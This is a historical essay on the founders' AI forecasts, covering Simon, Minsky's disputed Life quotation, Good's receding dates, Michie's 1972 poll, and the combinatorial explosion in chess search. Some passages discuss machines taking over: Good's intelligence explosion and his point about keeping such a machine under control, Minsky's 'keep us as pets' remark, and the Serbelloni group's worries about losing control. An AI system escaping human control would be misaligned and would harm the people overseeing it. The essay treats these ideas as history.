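The first published objection came within months. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, wrote to the journal in March 1958. His letter, *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." He called this the Principle of Optimism. The principle is a joke, but it describes a real asymmetry, because one success refutes anyone who says machines will never do something, while anyone who says they soon will can keep waiting for it to happen.

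Bellman also thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining what these words mean when applied to machines. Simon and Newell summed up his charges in *Reply* (1958) as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them in turn. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, they replied that they meant by these words exactly what people mean when they describe human behaviour. This committed them to the claim that the Logic Theorist was thinking in the ordinary sense, not just producing the results that people produce by thinking.

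Hans Berliner, a strong chess player who later wrote chess programs, had a more practical objection. In a memoir that appears on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, he recalled reading about the program behind the chess prediction. "I laughed," he wrote, "because I knew too much about chess." He saw nothing in it that resembled master-level play, and it had never played in a tournament. Berliner was writing after Simon's death in 2001 and put the address in the wrong year, so he may have embellished the story. But Simon himself told Stewart that the program did not play well and that a ten-year-old had beaten it ("a pretty bright one, I should add").

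Forty years later, Simon still defended his predictions. In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the State University of New York at Buffalo, emailed him to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon supplied the reference and added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons, and ended with a joke: "Some people never seem to learn" (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998).

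All four ten-year predictions missed their date, and Simon could count three as successes only by making the tests easier. An error of a factor of four makes a ten-year forecast 30 years late, and would make a twenty-year forecast 60 years late.

Simon has a better claim to have been right about the direction of progress than about its timing. Computers did become better than people at chess, and they discovered and proved important theorems. This happened later than he predicted, but anyone who said in 1957 that it never would was wrong. Being right about the direction counts for a lot in an argument about whether machines can think, though it would have been much less useful to someone in 1957 deciding whether to prepare for such machines in ten years or in seventy.

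Whenever Berliner raised the chess prediction with him, Simon defended it, accurate or not, by saying that science needs such predictions because they galvanise a field towards important goals. His own recruiting is some evidence for this. He hired the student chess player George Baylor to work on chess programs and encouraged Berliner to come to Carnegie Mellon, where Berliner wrote a thesis on computer chess. But Simon told Stewart that the prediction failed because he had expected a huge increase in effort on computer chess, "and there wasn't". If so, the prediction did little to galvanise the field in the ten years it covered.

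In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, and the only exception he allowed was for rules that barred computers from competing. His excuse also adds the condition that enough people work on the problem. If he had stated that condition in 1957, his audience could have asked how many people it would take and whether anyone was likely to pay them.

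## Minsky's and Good's forecasts, and one disputed quotation

Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good, like Simon, expected human-level machines within decades. Minsky made such forecasts in 1961 and 1967, and Good made four between 1959 and 1970. A 1970 magazine article attributed the most famous forecast of the period to Minsky, who denied having said it.

### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

Minsky wrote in his survey of the field, completed in late 1960, that he did not intend to guess about the future. He was confident that "sooner or later" people would build programs of great problem-solving ability by combining many methods of searching, planning and recognising patterns, but he gave no date. He warned that any simple, single idea for building an intelligent machine would fail "rather sharply" at some modest level of difficulty.

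He went further in 1961. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that he was very optimistic and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". This would require a machine to do better than people across the whole range of intellectual work, which is more than Simon's forecast required. The absence of such a machine doesn't strictly refute the statement, because Minsky said "may". The deadline is also loose, since "our lifetime" could include people younger than Minsky, and someone who was 20 in 1961 would be 85 in 2026.

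Human-level intelligence is also hard to define. In his survey, Minsky said that "intelligence" seemed to him to mean little more than the performances that people respect but do not understand. By that definition, a skill stops counting as intelligence once programmers understand how to produce it, so a machine could keep improving without ever counting as more intelligent than a person.

Minsky's 1967 forecast is much firmer. He was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That wording leaves room for a few exceptions. A machine that couldn't write good poetry might still qualify, but it would have to manage most other intellectual work, including conversation, science and running a business. No machine came close by the implied deadline of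 1992 to 1997.

Minsky sounded less optimistic long before the deadline. American Heritage (2001) quotes him as admitting in 1982 that the AI problem was "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken". In 1984, according to a *Fortune* article that Muehlhauser quotes, Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank argued that the expert systems then in fashion relied largely on 20-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. If so, the methods behind the field's main commercial success predated the 1967 forecast.

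### Three to eight years

On 20 November 1970, *Life* magazine published *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. The issue's contents page advertised "the fearsome reality of a machine with a mind of its own". Darrach wrote that Minsky had recently told him that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". The machine would then "begin to educate itself with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have "incalculable" powers a few months after that.

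The forecast was that such a machine would exist by some time between late 1973 and late 1978. Minsky's supposed examples included greasing a car and having a fight, so the machine would also have needed a capable body. The founders made no other forecast of so capable a machine so soon.

People have often copied the passage inaccurately. In Muehlhauser's transcription the machine will "be able to educate itself", but the printed article says it will begin to educate itself. A web post, *This week in The History of AI*, drops the word "from" and calls the robot "Shakey the Dog". More seriously, American Heritage has Minsky adding to his 1967 forecast that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets". This looks like a garbled version of another remark in Darrach's article, where Minsky says, without giving a date, that if people are lucky, computers that had taken control "might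 decide to keep us as pets".

### Did Minsky say it?

Darrach is the only witness to the remark. Minsky's objections are known mostly from second-hand accounts. Muehlhauser quotes two historians of AI, Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, who both report that Minsky protested in writing after the article appeared. McCorduck describes a "long rebuttal", but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

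Minsky's denial is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who has made a rash remark to a journalist also has a reason to deny it. If Minsky was 95 per cent likely to deny an invented quotation and 50 per cent likely to deny a real but embarrassing one, his denial would roughly double the odds that Darrach invented the quotation. These percentages are guesses, but any reasonable ones would leave it uncertain whether the quotation was real.

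Bert Raphael's testimony is more damaging. Raphael, a leader of the Shakey project who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, told McCorduck that the team was switching computer systems throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything. He also said that many of the article's direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

Darrach opens the article with a demonstration he claims to have watched. A scientist types an order to push a block off a platform. The robot rolls down a corridor at about four miles an hour, looks in at each open door and finds the platform in the fourth room. It pushes a ramp against the platform, detects that only one corner is touching, closes the gap, drives up and pushes the block off. Darrach says the sight gave him gooseflesh. If Raphael is right, Darrach made up the entire scene, and a reporter who did that could easily have made up a few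 sentences for Minsky. Raphael had his own reasons to distance himself from an embarrassing article, but Crevier supports him on the robot's abilities, writing in his history that Shakey "could barely negotiate straight corridors".

Darrach also misspells the robot's name and calls the mathematician Alan Turing "Ronald". These errors suggest haste, but a reporter who gets a name wrong can still record a remark correctly. His exaggerations matter more, because a reporter who exaggerated what machines could do might also have exaggerated what Minsky expected of them. Darrach writes that Shakey, with the right equipment and basic instructions, could travel about the moon for months without direction from earth. He also mentions a checkers program that could beat all but a few of the world's best players, although Samuel had reported three years earlier that his program could not outplay masters.

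Darrach reports that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun trying to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, which fits badly with the quotation. Papert complained that it took a page of instructions to explain that when Mary had a little lamb, she didn't have it for lunch. Someone facing this problem in the autumn of 1970 had good reason to doubt that a machine would be reading Shakespeare by 1973. But the project's schedule was ambitious, since Darrach describes it as a two-year "crash attack" on the problem of learning.

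Minsky's own writing is the best evidence that he did say something of the kind. In 1967 he was convinced that AI would be substantially solved within a generation, which allows for a much earlier date. He was also familiar with the idea of a machine that educates itself. In his 1960 survey he described applying a problem-solving program to improving its own methods as an old idea. This makes the general drift of the quotation believable but lends little support to its figures, since the quotation's range of 1973 to 1978 is 19 years earlier than 1992 to 1997, a generation after 1967.

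There is also reason to doubt Minsky's memory of what he had believed. In the 1997 interview he said that he had accepted McCarthy's joking estimate of "four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky endorsing it before 1981, and it is hard to square with the confidence of 1967. (A range that begins at four years might also have tempted a journalist to quote only the near end, but no evidence shows that this happened.)

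Another of his recollections raises the same doubt. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded life stories, Minsky recalled telling the director Stanley Kubrick, whom he advised on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, that by 2001 computers would have very good voices but probably wouldn't understand very well what they were saying. He noted that this had turned out to be true. The film came out in 1968, so Minsky would have given this advice at about the time he was forecasting in print that AI would be substantially solved before 2001. Either he was more cautious in private, or he remembered his prediction as more accurate than it was.

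Darrach wrote that he had checked the forecast with other AI researchers. He reported that many thought it "somewhat wishful" and that a common reply was "give us 15 years", which would mean 1985, but that all of them agreed the machine would come. He also mentioned that Shakey understood only about 100 words of written English and that computers struggled to distinguish spoken words from noise. A reporter who cared only about drama could have left all this out. But Darrach did not name the researchers, and his word is again the only evidence for what they said.

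Minsky probably told Darrach something optimistic about machines that match people and then improve themselves. Whether he said "three to eight years" is unknown, and the invented quotations that Raphael described make it unsafe to assume he did. The passage is good evidence of what *Life* told its readers in 1970. Anyone who cites it as Minsky's forecast should add that he denied it, and no argument about the founders' record should depend on it.

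### Good's intelligence explosion

Darrach also reported that researchers at MIT expected a computer to design a more intelligent computer, "and so on indefinitely". Good had described such a process eleven years earlier, in a lecture on 2 June 1959 at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York. He was then working for Britain's Royal Naval Scientific Service. IBM printed the lecture as Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (perceptrons were simple networks that learned from examples). According to Muehlhauser, Good argued that once a machine was good enough, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, people could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology.

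The best-known version of the argument is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, and it has four steps:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses people at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would be "left far behind".

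Step 3 follows from the definition in step 1. Step 4 also assumes that the improvements do not shrink too quickly. If the first machine's successor gains one unit of ability, the next gains half a unit, the next a quarter and so on, the total gain never exceeds two units. If each gain is at least as large as the last, the total grows without limit. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but the definition alone does not determine which case applies.

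Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers.

The argument covers only what happens after the first such machine exists, so it doesn't provide a date. To estimate one, Good had to judge how hard the earlier stages were. In 1962, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then probably produce a machine with the intelligence of a baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce a "baby Newton". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design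 a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978. His forecast assumed that someone could build the lizard-level machine, which nobody had yet done, and that more money would then be enough to reach the intelligence of a baby.

Good made a similar assumption in 1965. The British computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build it could get ultraintelligence for double the cost. If so, it matters little that his forecasts are for different targets.

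Good had a better idea than Minsky of what kind of machine would succeed, though he put the date much too early. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that learned from reward and punishment, and he thought teaching it would resemble teaching a child. In his 1960 survey, Minsky predicted that brain-like networks would "never threaten to compete" in problem-solving power with programs that people had designed more deliberately. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are very large neural networks.

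### How Good's date receded

| Year | Target | Date | Years ahead | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 | 20 | A factor of 1½ either way, if it happens within 100 years, which is "odds on" |
| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines | 1978 | 16 | None for the date; a factor of ten either way for the cost |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | Up to 35 | "More probable than not" |
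| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | 24 | Ten years either way |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good postponed his predicted date for the machine by 16 years. By his own estimate, it was therefore eight years further away in 1970 than it had been in 1962.

In 1965 Good forecast that the ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive by 2000, a prediction that organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* reproduces. That forecast is consistent with his still expecting the machine in 1978, but he seems to have given up that date by May 1964, when he finished revising the paper. He wrote there that by about 1980 the feats of people and computers working closely together would probably encourage large grants for further development, so he evidently expected the machine later still.

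Good saw money as one of the obstacles. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain, and of a whole man, might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million. This was about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, or about 0.3 per cent of the cost of the simulation. He wrote that the machine would not reach the drawing board "until many people have talked big, and others have built small".

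It was reasonable for Good to postpone his date when progress was slow, and none of the other founders in this history published a comparable series of revisions. He was also the only one to attach error ranges and odds to his forecasts. The ranges, which ended in 1989 and 2004, were too narrow, because the machines he had described had not been built by either date.

Good's misses look less bad because he gave odds, and "odds on" means only that something is more likely than not. Suppose that in 1959 he gave a useful artificial brain a 60 per cent chance of arriving within a century, and was certain that it would arrive within his range if it came at all. He would then have given a 40 per cent chance that it would not arrive by 1989. Someone who thinks an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not by 2000 may also think it quite likely that there won't be one, whereas Minsky, who said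 he was "convinced", left much less room for error.

### The record without the *Life* quotation

Without the *Life* quotation, only one of Minsky's forecasts has a fairly definite deadline, which fell in the 1990s. There would then be no reliable source for the popular belief that he promised a human mind in a machine within a few years.

The disputed *Life* quotation has much less effect on the founders' record as a whole. Seven other forecasts give a time by which machines would match or exceed people in at least intellectual work. Four are Good's, one is Minsky's from 1967, and two are Simon's from 1960, which allowed about ten years for duplicating the brain's problem-solving abilities and twenty for any human job. If Minsky's generation is counted as 27½ years and Good's "within the twentieth century" as 35, the median of the seven is 20 years. Adding the *Life* quotation, at three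 to eight years, leaves the median at 20. Removing Good's four forecasts from the original seven also leaves it at 20.

The disputed quotation mainly affects whether the shortest forecast is Minsky's three to eight years or Simon's ten. The other seven forecasts had also missed their dates by the end of 2004, so the founders were too optimistic whether or not Darrach quoted Minsky correctly.

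## What the rest of the field expected

The dated forecasts described so far all come from Simon and Newell, Minsky, and Good, though people who cite them often attribute them to "the experts", as if most AI researchers had agreed. The best evidence of what the others thought is a 1972 poll. About a quarter of respondents expected a machine with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while the largest group thought it would take more than 50.

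### The poll of 1972

The results appeared in Donald Michie's *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature* in 1973. Michie directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh and had been a wartime codebreaker with Good. He wanted an objective basis for predicting how fast the field would develop, but admitted that none existed and that he could only record opinions. The respondents were 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field".

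One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with adult human-level intelligence. Michie printed the answers as a graph, and Muehlhauser gives the percentages from another 1973 paper. The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. The approximate numbers in the table are based on the 63 respondents that Grace (2015) counts in *Michie and overoptimism*.

| Answer in 1972 | Share | People | Latest date | Result |
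|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years or less | 27% | About 17 | 1992 | Wrong |
| 20 to 50 years | 32% | About 20 | 2022 | Wrong |
| More than 50 years | 42% | About 26 | None | Right |

When Grace wrote in 2015, almost three quarters of these forecasts could still come true. The fifty-year mark passed in 2022 without a machine that could do the full range of an adult's intellectual work, so about 59 per cent have now failed. The other 42 per cent were right, but "more than 50 years" was easy to get right because it covered any later date, as well as never.

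The failures also differ in size. If, for illustration, human-level machines arrived in 2030, a 50-year forecast made in 1972 would have been 8 years too early, while Simon's 20-year forecast of 1960 would have been 50 years too early.

Michie did not explain how he chose the 67 people, how many others declined, or how many of the 67 worked on AI. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a page from a research group that studies AI forecasts, it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. If the 63 had been a random sample, the usual margin of error would put the share of the field expecting success within 20 years between 16 and 38 per cent. Nobody knows how far they were from a random sample, so the true share might lie outside that range.

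The respondents do not seem to have stated how confident they were, either. Someone who answered 20 years could have been nearly certain or could have thought it slightly more likely than not.

They also had only about five answers to choose from. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, but Grace suggests that some people who thought 35 years most likely may have rounded up to 50. If the actual estimates of those who chose 50 were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. AI Impacts writes that almost all participants expected to wait more than 20 years, which fits the percentages only if most of those who chose "20" meant somewhat longer.

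### Were the respondents optimists?

Grace argues that the respondents were not especially optimistic. Their median of 50 years was longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of almost all later surveys up to 2015. She also answers the objection that Michie's group might have been unusual. The largest collection of AI predictions she knew of contained only eleven others from before 1980, so if Michie's 63 respondents disagreed with those eleven, it would make more sense to call the eleven unusual.

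This last step works only if the eleven and the 63 made their forecasts at about the same time. Several of the founders' boldest forecasts date from 1957 to 1962. By 1972 researchers had seen all of Simon's ten-year predictions miss their date, which may have made some of them more cautious. Grace allows that the field may have been extremely optimistic in its first years. The poll refutes the common joke that AI researchers have always said "twenty years", but it doesn't show what most of them would have said in 1960.

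Comparing the forecasts with later surveys is also a lenient test, because a median of 50 years may be cautious by the standards of 2015 and still be too early. Most of the respondents named a date that has already passed.

### Dates for products

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973) asked AI experts about hypothetical products that the research might lead to, rather than about human-level intelligence. They asked when each product would exist as a prototype, when it would be on sale, and whether its uses were possible and desirable.

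They used the Delphi method, which RAND had invented for long-range forecasting. In a typical Delphi study, the organisers question each expert separately. They then send everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons people gave, and invite the experts to revise their answers. After a few rounds they report the median and the spread. Because the experts don't know who gave which answer, a famous colleague has less influence than in a meeting.

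The method can also make a group look more certain than it should be. Suppose five experts say that a product will take 10, 15, 20, 40 and 100 years. They learn that the median is 20 and change their answers to 15, 18, 20, 25 and 40. The range shrinks from 90 years to 25, although nobody has learned anything new about the product. The agreement is useful if the outliers moved because they read a good argument, but it means little if they moved to avoid standing out.

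Forecasts about products can each prove wrong separately, often within a few years, so forecasters can find out early whether they are too optimistic. These forecasts don't give a date for human-level machines unless someone also says which products would together amount to such a machine.

Firschein and colleagues themselves considered machine intelligence comparable in complexity to human thought "still remote." Two of the four worked at the Stanford Research Institute, where Shakey was developed. Less than three years earlier, *Life* had said that AI researchers commonly expected a machine of average human intelligence within 15 years.

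Their paper also contains a table of opinions on human-level machines, but this appears to be Michie's poll again. Grace found the table mistakenly listed as a separate survey in a collection of AI predictions. Counting both makes it look as if there is twice as much evidence about the field's views as there is.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

In June 1972 Michie and nine other men spent five days at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, as guests of the Rockefeller Foundation, discussing the social effects of machine intelligence. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. McCarthy took part, although one history of AI says he refused to. The only member with no background in the subject was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. On the first day and again on the last, Michie handed out the questionnaire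 from his poll.

The group listed several dangers. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control of systems too complex to understand. Political megalomaniacs might use the machines, and countries might enter a "cut-throat" competition to develop them. Michie later described in more detail how city dwellers might come to depend on computer networks that ran their telephones, electricity, police and banks, and that nobody fully understood. Most of these dangers do not require human-level intelligence, so a person could take them seriously without expecting it soon.

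About half of those who answered a question in Michie's poll about the risk of machines eventually taking over called it "negligible". Most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". The question gave no date, so even the most worried respondents may have been thinking of a distant future.

At the end, the participants signed a conclusion that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and they recommended no action. Powell is not convinced that they thought human-level machines were far off, though their conclusion suggests it, and calls their claim that it was too early to speculate disingenuous. Michie had a reason to avoid alarming anyone, because he knew that James Lighthill's critical review of the field for the British government would soon threaten his funding. McCarthy had a more optimistic reason for waiting, since he expected AI to help people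 work out the consequences of different policies.

If Powell is right, the signed conclusion is poor evidence of what the participants believed about dates. Later events are slightly better evidence. Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to hold another meeting in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but he couldn't secure the money or the participants. People who expected machines to overtake them within twenty years might have shown more interest, though researchers busy with grants and programs can neglect a subject for many reasons.

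### Shannon and Pierce in 1961

There is some evidence of disagreement from the earlier years, when the founders were most confident. At a panel discussion in 1961, Shannon described a chart on which the mathematician Ed Moore had placed many of the scientists who worked with computers. It ranged from those who saw computers as "merely glorified slide rules" to those who thought computers were already close to thinking. Moore had put Shannon slightly towards the believers' end. The chart was about whether machines think, not when they would match people, but it suggests that computer scientists had no common view.

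Shannon based his own caution on a technical argument, which Muehlhauser quotes. A computer with enough memory can imitate any other machine, so if the brain is a machine, a computer can in principle imitate it. But the programmer needs an exact description of what is being imitated, and nobody had one for the brain. The imitation may also run much more slowly than the original. Shannon suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would require a new type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple function. He thought this might be "very difficult for humans to invent". The large neural networks of the 2020s mostly fit his description, although they run on conventional digital chips.

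In 1963, Shannon said that machines smarter than people were a long way off, and he compared AI research to drilling for oil: "many dry holes, a few gushers, but mostly unfinished drilling". He expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. He expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve cells in that time without a breakthrough in the study of the brain. He thought the brain had ten billion neurons, while the simulations had a few thousand at most. But in the same article he warned that prophets are usually too conservative about technology, because they extrapolate in a straight line while it grows exponentially.

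John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, lectured at the 1961 event. He admitted that he was not an expert on computers, then described the limits of existing AI programs. McCarthy replied that Pierce was right about present applications but that his general picture was "almost completely false", because it assumed computers would stay as they were. Pierce said he was "not at all converted".

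Minsky then offered to bet that an IBM 704 with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person, and that it could eventually read handwriting faster too. He doubted that a 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Pierce answered. "Will I live so long?"

Pierce had correctly seen that Minsky could not lose a bet with no deadline, so Minsky's willingness to make it did not show when he expected to win. Pierce gave no date himself and said he did not know what was going to happen. That was reasonable in 1961, but it gave later writers very little to quote.

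### Licklider's interim

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider conceded, partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, that machines would probably outdo the human brain at most kinds of thinking in the "distant future". He was more interested in the "fairly long interim" before then, when he expected people and computers to make the main intellectual advances together.

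Licklider estimated how long the interim would last by citing a study group on the future needs of the US Air Force. The group thought machines alone could not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership between people and computers, which left 15 years to use it, but he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Simon's forecast for 1980 dates from the same year. The Air Force group was probably too early as well, but it expected machines to do only a useful amount of military thinking, which is a far more modest target than doing any human job. Licklider treated even that date as little more than a guess.

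### Samuel marks his own predictions

Arthur Samuel was more optimistic than Shannon or Licklider. In *AI, Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going* (1983), he assessed the accuracy of predictions for 1984 that he had written in 1963 and published in 1964.

His hardware predictions were very accurate. He had predicted computers 100 to 1,000 times as fast as those of the early 1960s, about a hundredth of the size and much cheaper, and in 1983 he reported that this had more or less come true. He had also predicted that people would use small personal computers to reach large central stores of data. He was less accurate about how people would use the machines, since he had expected libraries of printed books in the more advanced countries to survive only as museums.

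Samuel's AI predictions failed. He had expected that by 1984 computers would learn from experience and converse freely with their users, and that people would be able to telephone anyone in the world and hear a translation with only a slight delay. He still thought he had identified the right problems, but he had been "completely wrong in my belief that they would be solved in twenty years". He judged the predictions to be nearly as far from coming true as they had been in 1963.

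A machine that learns and converses need not match people at everything, so Samuel is not among those who gave a date for human-level intelligence. In 1962 he expected machines to "outperform man in most forms of mental activity", but he didn't say when. His case still shows that optimism about AI extended beyond Simon, Minsky and Good.

Samuel's account also weakens Simon's excuse that too little effort had gone into computer chess. Samuel wrote that his predictions had failed even though there had been much more AI research than he had thought possible in 1963, and the research had been good. He thought the field had put too little of its effort into learning. He predicted that there would be pocket computers that doubled as telephones in 2000, but said he was much less sure where AI research would be.

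### McCarthy's five to five hundred years

McCarthy's later statements are very different from the hopes he recalled from Dartmouth. In April 1972 he wrote to Michie that it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, but that nobody knew how long it would take. It could take five hundred years, he wrote, "but it may be only five". He thought researchers had most likely not identified the fundamental problems yet, and might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's. He also doubted that the Serbelloni meeting would be useful.

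In a 1974 draft of an article about AI, he wrote that a program with human-level intelligence was not near. He said it was "not possible to estimate" how far off it was, because people would almost certainly need some conceptual breakthroughs before they knew what programs to write. In 1977, according to Muehlhauser, he told a journalist that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and again gave a range of five to 500 years.

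McCarthy's range of five to 500 years is consistent with very different opinions. If he thought success was as likely to come in five to ten years as in ten to 20, and so on for each doubling, he would have given it a 30 per cent chance within 20 years and an even chance within 50, which is close to the answers in Michie's poll. If he thought every year from the fifth to the five hundredth was equally likely, he would have given it a 3 per cent chance within 20 years and an even chance within about 250. McCarthy never said how he spread the probability, and by 1974 he denied that anyone could make an estimate at all.

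Muehlhauser found no example of this range earlier than 1977, and guesses that in the first years McCarthy had expectations much like those of Simon and Minsky. But McCarthy used the range in his 1972 letter to Michie, less than 18 months after the *Life* article appeared. This makes Minsky's memory of having shared McCarthy's view around 1970 somewhat easier to believe. Still, by 1972 the decade that McCarthy had reportedly allowed for his Stanford project was nearly over, and he may have become cautious only then.

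### Which forecasts people remember

Muehlhauser found that most early publications on AI give no opinion on how quickly the field would reach human-level intelligence. It is therefore risky to judge what researchers thought from the few who gave dates, because of a selection effect: bold statements are more likely to be published, quoted and remembered. A magazine may want to print a prediction that a thinking machine will arrive in ten years, but someone who has no idea when it will come has little reason to write an article saying so. Later writers then quote the most striking of the printed forecasts.

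The distortion can be large. If 27 per cent of a field's researchers expect success within 20 years, as in Michie's poll, and they are ten times as likely as the others to publish a date, there will be 270 short forecasts in print for every 73 longer ones. Almost four in five published forecasts would then predict human-level machines within 20 years. The factor of ten is invented, but even a factor of three would make the short forecasts a narrow majority.

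Muehlhauser's review gives some idea of how thin the record is. He traced forecasts to their original wording, read or skimmed several histories of AI, and examined a collection of 65 published forecasts that other researchers had assembled and that people have used to look for patterns in AI predictions. Only five come from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 come from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 come from interviews by one man in 2011 and 2012. The other 19 fall outside these groups (Muehlhauser's page has 29, but that would make the total 75). He noted that collectors with different social networks might have found quite different forecasts, and he came across several that were missing from the collection.

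The selection effect does not prove that the silent researchers were sceptics. Muehlhauser looked for other AI scientists of the period who had published pessimistic forecasts and found none apart from Shannon, though he described his search as incomplete. The sceptics may have kept quiet, or there may have been hardly any. Some of the histories he quotes describe general optimism. According to one, most researchers in the early days thought they would understand how people think within a matter of years. But these accounts appeared decades later, and their writers may also have remembered the boldest people best.

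Muehlhauser also asked what he would have believed at the time. He thinks he might well have shared the optimism of people like Simon and Minsky if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly in their company. With more than 40 hours of study, he thinks he would probably have agreed more with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a detailed critique of AI. This is weak evidence because, as he acknowledges, he knew how the predictions had turned out. Pierce, however, did not know the outcome when he disagreed in person with two of the field's leading experts.

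### Who counts as "the experts"

Selection bias can't explain away the founders' record, because the four proposers of the Dartmouth meeting, together with Newell and Simon, are grouped here for founding the field, whatever they had predicted. Simon and Minsky forecast human-level machines within decades, Newell put his name to the ten-year predictions, and McCarthy probably shared their expectations at first. Shannon did not, and Rochester gave no date. At least half of the six were therefore far too optimistic.

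The argument's first premise, that leading experts forecast human-level machines within years or a few decades, is true of these people. In 1972, many researchers expected to wait more than twenty or thirty years, so the premise does not hold for the whole field if that is what "a few decades" means. If it means fifty years, most of Michie's respondents made the same mistake, though a milder one.

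The forecasts of Simon and Minsky are the natural precedent for the dates that heads of AI companies announce today. Michie's poll, whose median answer was 50 years, is a better precedent for current surveys of researchers.

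## Why early successes did not lead to general intelligence

The founders based their forecasts on programs that worked. By 1965 the Logic Theorist had proved theorems, Samuel's program had beaten a former Connecticut checkers champion, and other programs could look up Russian words and read hand-sent Morse code. The founders wrongly expected similar methods to handle larger and less tidy problems. The number of possibilities grew too fast as problems got larger, and the early problems left out most of what makes real ones hard. Nobody could write down the everyday knowledge that language depends on, and researchers misjudged which human abilities would be hardest to copy.

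### Combinatorial explosion

A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves. If a program examines every move, every reply to each move and so on, the number of positions multiplies by about 35 with each further turn. Researchers call this exponential growth the combinatorial explosion. The table counts each side's turn as one move and assumes a program that examines 1,000 positions a second.

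| Moves ahead | Positions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | About 1 second |
| 4 | 1.5 million | 25 minutes |
| 6 | 1.84 billion | 21 days |
| 8 | 2.25 trillion | 71 years |

A computer 1,000 times as fast would look only about two moves further ahead in the same time, because two more moves multiply the work by 35², or 1,225.

A method can succeed at one game and fail at a similar one. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Minsky's colleague Papert took 7 as a plausible average number of legal moves per turn in checkers and 30 in chess. With those figures, looking eight moves ahead would take 96 minutes in checkers and 21 years in chess.

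Alpha-beta pruning, which McCarthy thought of at Dartmouth, gives the same answer as a full search but examines fewer positions. If the program always tries the best move first, it needs to examine only about 3 million positions to look eight moves ahead. Even then, looking 16 moves ahead would take more than a century.

Programmers could save more time by using heuristics to discard moves that look unpromising. A program that keeps only 5 moves out of 35 at each turn can search eight moves ahead in six and a half minutes, but it may discard the best move. If it keeps the best move 95 per cent of the time at each turn, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it keeps all eight moves of the best line is 0.95⁸, or about 66 per cent.

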